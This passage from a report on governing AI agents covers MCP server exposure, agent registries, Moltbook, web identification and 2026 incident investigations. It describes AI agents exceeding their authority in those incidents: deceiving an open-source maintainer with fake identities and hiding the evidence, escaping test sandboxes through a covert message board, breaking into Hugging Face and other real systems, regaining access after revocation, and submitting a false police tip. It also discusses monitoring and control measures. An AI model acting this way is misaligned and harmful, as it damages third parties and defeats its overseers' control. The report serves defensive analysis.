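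Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a credential, 2,312 (29%) required a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The open access is partly a legacy of the first version of MCP, from November 2024. That version did not require authentication for remote servers because developers had designed it for tools on the same computer as the agent.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One exposed a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of servers that put valuable data at risk, though a few clearly do.

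A server can use OAuth without anyone having decided which agents to admit. Of the servers that used it, 1,118 advertised that new client programs could register themselves. A user normally still has to log in and approve access, so weaknesses in that process matter. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of these servers and found at least one flaw in each, and 325 in total. But they had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, and those may well have been safer.

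For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) used eleven sources to scan for public MCP servers four times in July 2026, and confirmed 640. Of the 414 tested in depth, 91.8% did not use OAuth. Padilla later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a key. A separate measure in the third scan found that 106 of 464 servers let callers use tools without any credential.

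| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No credential required | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |
| No OAuth (a key may be required) | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

Padilla's figure is lower on the first measure and higher on the second, so the two scans don't show whether authentication improved or worsened. The 91.8% also comes from a skewed sample. Padilla excluded servers that responded with an authentication error, and states in the paper's ethics section that the tests covered only servers with no authentication requirement, so a high share without OAuth was almost inevitable.

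Padilla also counted 687 tools across the 640 servers that appeared to let a caller run commands on the host computer without a credential. One server can offer many such tools, so the count does not show how many servers had one. Padilla identified the tools mostly from their names, descriptions and listed inputs, so some may do less than they advertise, though an attacker would need only one that worked.

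The set of reachable servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Some had probably only restarted, or were running on a developer's laptop that had gone offline. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated as critical risks, only 9 (22%) were unreachable. A company that listed its servers once a quarter would have little idea what was running in between, though its servers may be more stable than those in Padilla's sample, which includes many hobby projects.

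The two studies cover only some MCP servers. Padilla reports that the search company Censys counted about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026, and Padilla confirmed about 3% as many. Both studies also exclude servers inside company networks and on users' own machines, which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. Anyone can add an agent to the registries that follow it for a small fee. Each entry belongs to a wallet, an account that its owner controls with a private key, and should link to a file that describes the agent and its services. Clients can leave public feedback about an agent.

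For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations made on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
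| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

Only about 12,000 registrations, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the count includes any service the owner declared, so the number of working agents could be lower. It could also be somewhat higher, because an agent may work even if its file is in the wrong format.

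Many entries were near copies of one another. About 98,700 agents had a usable description, but they shared only 14,530 different texts. The 50 most common texts covered 77.3% of those agents. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all the entries, and one batch contained 182 agents.

Ownership is harder to interpret than the table suggests. On Base, the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and then passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so an address that registers many agents doesn't always operate them. On BNB Smart Chain, agents are spread fairly evenly across wallets, but two templates account for 85.2% of the agents with usable descriptions. One owner may be behind many of these wallets, as Douceur's analysis of Sybil attacks would predict, because the registry can prove which wallet owns an agent but not who owns the wallet.

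The feedback is even less reliable. Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers on all three blockchains as accounts acting together in groups. Removing those accounts' reviews left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no valid feedback. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

A single review can be enough, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One new review with a score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero:

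(1,552 × 99.9 − 155,045) ÷ 1,553 ≈ 0.

The standard's designers partly expected this. They warn against averaging everyone's reviews and advise readers to choose reviewers they trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet. A score of 99.9 therefore gives the firm almost no reason to trust a supplier's agent.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It drew worldwide attention when agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. It was also an accidental test of what happens when a service admits agents without checking who is behind them.

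An agent joined Moltbook with an API key, a string of characters that identifies a program to a service. Linking the agent to a human was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). The platform claimed 1.5 million agents within days. The security company Wiz then found the platform's database unprotected and discovered that about 17,000 human accounts controlled all of the agents, an average of 88 each. Li (2026) adds in *The Moltbook Illusion* that one person could create any number of agents, and that anyone with an API key could post as any agent.

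The average of 88 agents per person counts registrations, and most of these were only names, as on the blockchains. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12%, had ever posted or commented. If the same 17,000 people ran all of those, the average would be about 11 active agents each.

Li tried to identify which Moltbook accounts were acting without human prompting. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent should therefore post fairly regularly unless its owner keeps prompting it. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 13 and 1 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3.

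Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. An outage provided a partial check, because Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, compared with 36.9% overall.

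This supports the idea that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but the method measures only how regularly an account posts, which doesn't establish who controls it. A person can schedule posts at regular times, and an agent that wakes every four hours may post irregularly because it doesn't post every time it wakes. Li's two other signs of human involvement, taken from the content of posts and the owners' profiles, showed no relation to the timing. The percentages also cover fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 agents in the data. A firmer finding is that four accounts, posting within a second of one another, wrote 32% of all the comments until the platform intervened.

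Researchers have disagreed about what the Moltbook data represent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as a language model with no humans involved. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) avoids claims about who was behind the accounts because verification was weak. The second approach is safer, because Moltbook did not verify whether an account was an autonomous agent, an agent directed by a human, or a human. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which followed the site until the end of March, still could not distinguish between these cases.

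### Whether agents identify themselves

On most websites, agents and people use the same pages. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had published about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a short text naming the software. Anyone can copy this string, so websites need a way to check it. Seven of the 30 agents had a stable string and a published list of the network addresses they used, which a website could compare with the request. Six used strings like Chrome's and ordinary home or local addresses, which made their requests look as if they came from people. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

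These are counts of products, and one popular agent may account for far more traffic than the other 29 combined. Staufer and colleagues also worked from documents without testing the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers have written down. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers made substantive comments.

Legitimate agents have a practical reason to conceal their identity, because some websites refuse requests from agents that they would accept from a browser. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sent requests to 4,705 popular websites in October 2026 and changed only the name in the user-agent string. They found that 21.2% of sites refused a request under the name of ChatGPT's web-reading agent but accepted the same request under Chrome's name. The refusal rate was 0.5% under Firefox's name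 and 5.7% under the name of an unknown research bot.

The researchers were not OpenAI, so they could not prove that their requests came from it. To test whether this mattered, they used Anthropic's real web-reading agent, which sends requests from addresses that Anthropic publishes. The agent requested 180 pages that websites had refused to give the researchers' imitation of it. It obtained 77% of them, and the websites blocked only 2%. In most of the other cases, the agent itself declined to fetch the page or an error occurred. Many websites therefore seem to refuse suspected impostors, and a known company's agent can get in by proving its identity.

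An independent developer's agent usually has no published addresses, so it can't use them to prove its identity. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same software claimed to be Chrome. As argued earlier about registries, owners have little reason to register their agents until websites reward it, but here websites penalise an agent for giving its name without proof. Signed requests would let a small developer prove an agent's identity without owning a block of addresses, though only if websites accepted the signatures.

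It is unclear how much agent traffic is signed. *The age of agents* describes a scheme for recognising agents by their signatures, run by Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites. Cloudflare's later report, *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, states that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. But non-human traffic includes search engines, crawlers that collect training data and simple scripts. The report gives no figure for signed requests. Cloudflare sells tools for identifying and blocking bots, so it benefits when website owners worry about them.

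### Surveys of organisations

Outside researchers can't scan for most of a company's agents, so the obvious alternative is to ask the company. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. That wording covers anything from one trial project to thousands of agents in daily use. Staufer and colleagues caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest, and McKinsey, a consultancy, advises companies on adopting AI.

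Questions about misbehaviour are more sensitive to wording. Suppose a survey asks whether any of a company's agents has ever exceeded its task, and 80% of companies say yes. This doesn't mean that 80% of agents exceed their tasks. If each agent has a chance p of ever doing so, independently of the others, the chance that a company with n agents says yes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

About 80% of companies with 100 agents each would say yes if p were only 1.6%, compared with about 5% of companies with three agents each. A survey of large companies will therefore show more trouble than a survey of small ones, even if their agents behave identically.

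Severity matters too, because "exceeded its task" could describe an agent that opened one unnecessary folder or one that emptied a bank account. A sponsor that sells access controls would have an interest in reporting both in a single total. To estimate how often unauthorised agents cause harm, a survey would have to ask how many agents each company ran, over what period, how many incidents it had and what each one cost.

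Shared credentials make those questions hard to answer even for an honest respondent, because the company's logs may not show which agent did what. A manager asked about shared credentials may also describe the company's policy rather than its practice, which only an inspection of the tokens in use would reveal.

Unknown agents pose a more basic problem, because respondents can't count agents their company hasn't found. A company that searches thoroughly might report 40 unapproved agents, while one that has never looked reports none. The firm could honestly report no unknown agents while its forgotten invoice reader was still running.

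## Incident reports from developers and evaluators

A company that investigates its own agent can recover details that no survey would collect, such as each command the agent ran and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each published such investigations. They are strong evidence that agents can exceed their authority with no attacker involved, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

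### A security test with open internet access

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, set agents a security challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines separated from the institute's other systems, but had open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do without them. It did not tell the agents to use the internet only for downloads or to avoid deceiving people.

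Agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

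The runs were supposed to be independent, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used those accounts.

A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

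AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run, and staff must justify internet access for each test. AISI also checks that tasks are solvable, because a faulty prompt had led some agents to conclude that they could not succeed without going beyond the task. The prompt only partly explains what happened, since an agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

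### The Hugging Face intrusion

The same month, a much larger group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact agents working on other tasks. They could install software from an internal package service, and many shared one credential for it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, running without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get.

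The agents used the package service as a message board. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent in a training run asked others for a file it couldn't find. By late May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but agents soon reached the internet again and searched for the test's answers. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

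Messages from other agents changed what some agents treated as permitted. One agent reasoned that its task did not cover an outside company's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The agent that posted the message had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, so it could not authorise another agent to act on them. Other agents read the board and refused to join in, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

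Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was affected.

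By the time OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, the agents were breaking into its own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a network alert to a test that was using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of that response did not realise how important the messages were. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the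 internet a day later.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model and is moving risky work into more isolated environments. It now requires automated systems to monitor its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It is also training models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

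### Agents acting alone

Agents can break into systems without help from other agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises provided by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence.

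Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case in them, dating from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

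In October, Anthropic reported a milder group of cases from tests and from its own staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

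Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send the police a tip about a homicide, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). It left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that this happened in Philadelphia in July and that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic responded to the website cases by restricting its models' internet access during testing.

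In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

### A stolen identity and an uninvited agent

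Human attackers caused two other incidents, which affected agents in ordinary commercial use. Drift, a chat agent sold by the company Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. It held tokens that let it save what it learned to those customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thieves used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data from many companies' accounts, and searched the data for more credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. The chat agent had not misbehaved, but Salesforce's systems could not distinguish the thieves' requests from the agent's.

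The second incident involved Cline, a programming agent that developers install from a public package library. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing credential to release a version that also installed OpenClaw, the agent software behind most Moltbook accounts, on the developer's computer. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline's maintainers withdrew it. The maintainers had tried to revoke the credential a week earlier, after a security researcher's warning, but had deleted the wrong one. They have since switched to short-lived publishing credentials.

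### Which controls would have helped

The table groups the cases by kind and lists a judgement on each control. "Trace" means the control would only have helped establish whose agent it was.

| Case | Kind of rogue agent | Agents involved | Narrower permissions | Registration | Faster revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Exceeded its task | Mainly one; others reused its accounts | Prevent | Trace | Limit |
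| Hugging Face | Exceeded their task, partly as impostors | Many | Limit | Trace, at best | Limit |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Exceeded its task | One in each | Prevent | Trace | Little effect |
| Anthropic's website cases | Exceeded its task | Apparently one in each | Prevent most | Trace | Little effect |
| Medicare portal | Exceeded its task | Apparently one | Probably prevent | Trace | Unclear |
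| Drift | Impostor | None; people used one agent's tokens | Limit | No effect | Limit |
| Cline | Unadmitted | One per computer | Prevent | Limit | Prevent |

The first five rows would probably also count as control incidents under the American agencies' definition, because nobody instructed the agents to act as they did. The last two would not, because attackers were in charge. The Cline case may have started with a compromised agent. The researcher had warned that text in a bug report could take over an agent that sorted such reports and expose the publishing credentials.

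None of the cases clearly involved a forgotten agent, though several involved credentials that somebody should have revoked. The 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials still worked when the agents found them, as did Cline's.

Narrower permissions look like the most useful control overall. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, so AISI could have let them fetch files from a list of approved sites and blocked them from posting anything. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the agents' instructions ruled out internet access but the network allowed it. A control outside the model would have enforced the restriction. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

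The Hugging Face case shows that restricting internet access is not enough on its own. OpenAI had already replaced open internet access with an internal package service, a restriction much like the one AISI lacked, but the agents got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Narrower permissions would still have helped. The agents built their first message board using only the shared credential OpenAI had given them, so a credential that allowed downloads but not uploads should have stopped that board. Narrower credentials at Hugging Face would have limited how far the intruders could spread.

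The board also greatly expanded what each agent could do. An agent that had found nothing itself could use credentials and methods that others had posted, and could steer agents with more access than it had. OpenAI had set permissions as if the runs were separate, but all the runs had access to the same package service.

Registering agents would have prevented very little. Hugging Face did not know from 16 July to at least 20 July whose agents had attacked it, and with a reliable ID it could have found out immediately. But agents using stolen accounts don't present their own IDs, so a registry would have helped only if Hugging Face had also required proof that each account's user was authorised to use it. In the Philadelphia case, with an ID on the form, the police would have known that the tip came from a machine and whom to call about it.

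A company list of approved agents would have made OpenClaw easier to spot on the computers of developers who installed the altered version of Cline, if someone had checked what was running there against the list. Such a list would not have helped against the Drift theft, because Drift was an agent that its customers had approved.

Revocation can't help with an action that takes seconds, such as submitting a form. It matters more when a thief keeps using a token for days. If Salesloft had revoked Drift's tokens on 10 August instead of 20 August, the thieves could have used them for about two days instead of at least ten.

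Thoroughness matters as much as speed when cutting off agents' access. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders then had to disable 311 repositories used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

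### How far the reports can be trusted

These cases are a selected sample, because AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI keep detailed transcripts, employ people who can read them and chose to publish what they found. A firm that buys its agents from a supplier may have neither the transcripts nor the staff, so a lack of reports from it is weak evidence about how its agents behave. The Hugging Face case is unusually well supported because the victim published first, without knowing that OpenAI was involved, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour. Most of the other cases rely largely on the account of the organisation whose agent misbehaved. That organisation has an interest in describing the damage as minor, although an AI company may also benefit from describing its models as powerful.

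AISI's report is one of the few that count uneventful runs. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about one in twelve, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. If those five had about nine runs each, a model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would still have a 12% chance of taking none. The runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

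Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents at least as serious as the four it already knew about. Claude's resulting rate of one in 120 million is not comparable with the rate in AISI's test, which is ten million times higher, because Anthropic deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts in which an agent had little chance of reaching the internet. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million for closer review. A useful rate would be based on the number of runs in which an agent could have done harm, but none of these reports gives that number for ordinary use.

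The most serious uninstructed cases happened in tests of how much damage a model could do. The developers' usual safeguards were off, and the tasks were sometimes impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. Anthropic also considers its four break-ins unlikely to recur where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The milder website cases are harder to dismiss as products of testing, because Anthropic's report on them covers its staff's use of Claude as well as tests.

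Agents may also have thought that everything around them was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. In its study of the four break-ins, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. Mistaking reality for a test therefore seems to be at most a partial excuse, and an agent's stated belief that its targets are simulated is poor evidence that it would behave better if it knew they were real.

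Reports also arrive late, and the delays vary. AISI published a week after its alert. Anthropic disclosed its January break-in in September and the July police tip in October, while Australia was told about Medicare after about three months. Counts based on the month in which incidents happened will therefore show too few incidents in the most recent months and have to be revised upwards later. In counts based on publication date, one company's search of its old transcripts can look like a sudden rise in incidents.

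## Official guidance, standards and law

Governments have so far published mostly voluntary advice about agents. The most detailed advice covers agents that an organisation runs itself and is less helpful for dealing with agents run by outsiders. All of the advice is expert judgement, though some recommendations match controls that researchers have tested, and others draw on incidents or long experience of securing ordinary software.

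### Who can act in each setting

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by the rules that any two agents are sure to share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

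| Setting | Who can admit an agent | Who can restrict it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Federated | Whoever the shared agreement names, often a platform | Its owner, and the platform for anything that passes between members | Its owner can shut it down; the platform can only suspend it from the shared system |
| Open | Nobody, for the environment as a whole | Its owner; others can only limit their own dealings with it | Only its owner, who may be unknown |

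Even an organisation with full control can fail to remove an agent. If it stops a coordinator that has started sub-agents, the sub-agents may keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinator pass any shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. A time limit would also have stopped the firm's forgotten invoice reader.

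A firm can misjudge which setting it is in. If it built its invoice system to deal with people at its suppliers, and one supplier then hands the job to an agent, the system now includes an agent that the firm does not govern, even though the firm has changed nothing. An outsider may also draw one of the firm's agents away from the shared rules by asking it to continue the conversation elsewhere. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a prompt injection led an agent to accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram.

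Federated governance makes mistakes harder to reverse. In an example from the report, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one organisation, somebody could cancel the order, but here the seller may already be acting on the deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest checking the agent's authority again before any commitment, as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires, and allowing a cooling-off period afterwards.

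In an open environment, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to order any of them to shut down. A company that runs an agent platform can issue identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to do so for anyone else's, and agents that people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer. If a failure spread through several registries and marketplaces, no single operator could halt it, and it is unclear whether the law would protect one that tried.

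That leaves an organisation with two options besides staying out. It can limit its agent so tightly that no stranger could do much damage through it, or it can join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation, most of which are immature. The first option suits the firm because its invoice reader only has to turn documents into data. The firm would still have to stop the rest of its system from treating that data as proof of whom to pay.

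Some of the report's recommendations have better support than others. The report gives one of its highest ratings to the structured handoff, in which agents exchange a form with named fields instead of free text. It cites a study that traced about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. The study is good evidence of the problem, but it does not measure how well forms solve it. A correctly completed form can also contain fraudulent information, such as a thief's account number.

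The case for mixing models from different companies is weaker. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called AI Village, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The group already included models from different companies. They conclude that diversity can lessen such a failure without preventing it, which fits the small benefit that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana measured.

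### The October 2026 practices

The American agencies' advice is narrower. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, though the agencies add that it may also suit companies that deploy them. The ten voluntary practices cover five stages:

- **Prepare:** design technical controls (1) and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond (2).
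- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity (3) and check that the monitors work and are secure (4).
- **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence (5) and shut down undesired activity (6).
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work (7).
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10).

The first practice includes the four controls that matter most for agents' authority. The agencies link them to existing cybersecurity standards, but experiments and incidents provide some evidence about each.

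| Advice | Evidence from experiments | Evidence from incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents only the access their tasks require | Good: permission systems stopped most or all attacks in several benchmarks | Narrower access would have prevented or limited most of the 2026 cases |
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | Some: self-copying instructions spread less well when agents saw fewer messages | OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board |
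| Allow network access only to listed addresses, through a monitored gateway | Little | AISI's agents had open access and misused it; OpenAI's agents escaped through a permitted service |
| Be able to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly | Little | AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert; OpenAI's agents regained access after it revoked their credentials |

The agencies tell companies to assume, when designing these controls, that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. A company using an allowlist should therefore treat every service on it as a possible way out. For the same reason, the agencies advise companies to look for unintended channels and for places where an agent could leave something behind, and to use single-use infrastructure where possible. Discarding a machine after each run prevents the next agent from finding notes on it. This would not have been enough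 in AISI's test, where an agent left its messages on a public website, so companies need the network restrictions too.

A terminated agent also has to stay stopped. The seventh practice, verifying containment before a restart, addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had when it resumed its security tests in July. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. That seems more useful for restarting than for stopping, since an agent can do a lot of damage while staff look for an executive. The agencies also recommend automatically enforcing responses that a company has agreed in advance, which would avoid that delay.

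The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, advice that conflicts with what companies do. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI monitoring because agents produce more data than people can read. The studies of correlated errors support the agencies' caution, but they don't solve the problem of data volume. A workable compromise might be to have AI systems sort the alerts and people investigate the serious ones, with network controls that don't depend on either.

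The agencies also encourage developers to use independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, instead of hiring established cybersecurity firms. But a firm that is good at investigating break-ins may know less about why a model attempted one.

A different criticism comes from Parnes (2026), who argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece, that the practices leave the victims of agent intrusions "dangerously exposed". The eighth practice does cover coordination with affected parties, and the second includes a channel through which they can report an incident to the developer. But every step is voluntary and controlled by the developer. A victim can use the reporting channel only if it knows whose agent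 attacked it, and Hugging Face did not know this when it disclosed its intrusion. It would have learned sooner only if OpenAI had noticed sooner and chosen to tell it.

The firm is in a similar position. If another company's agent got into its mailbox during a test, the practices would not give the firm a right to a warning or to the agent's logs. The practices were written to help developers prevent and manage incidents. Better prevention would protect outsiders too, so the criticism is mainly about what happens when prevention fails.

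### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is also working on how a company can tell its agents apart and control what each may do, a problem closer to the firm's daily business. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

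Much of the concept paper consists of questions. It asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how a company should issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action. It also asks how a company can apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The firm would need answers to all these questions before it could safely give its payments agent more freedom.

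The first stage would not help the firm with its supplier's agent, though, because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside a company, such as office assistants and agents that write software. They chose these because a company has more control over them. They exclude outside agents from untrusted sources but say that later stages could cover agents that deal with the public.

Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as still "planned". The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as soliciting comments. The centre has published a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback with no deadline. The number of responses shows strong interest but not agreement, and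 NIST has not yet produced a tested design that a company could copy.

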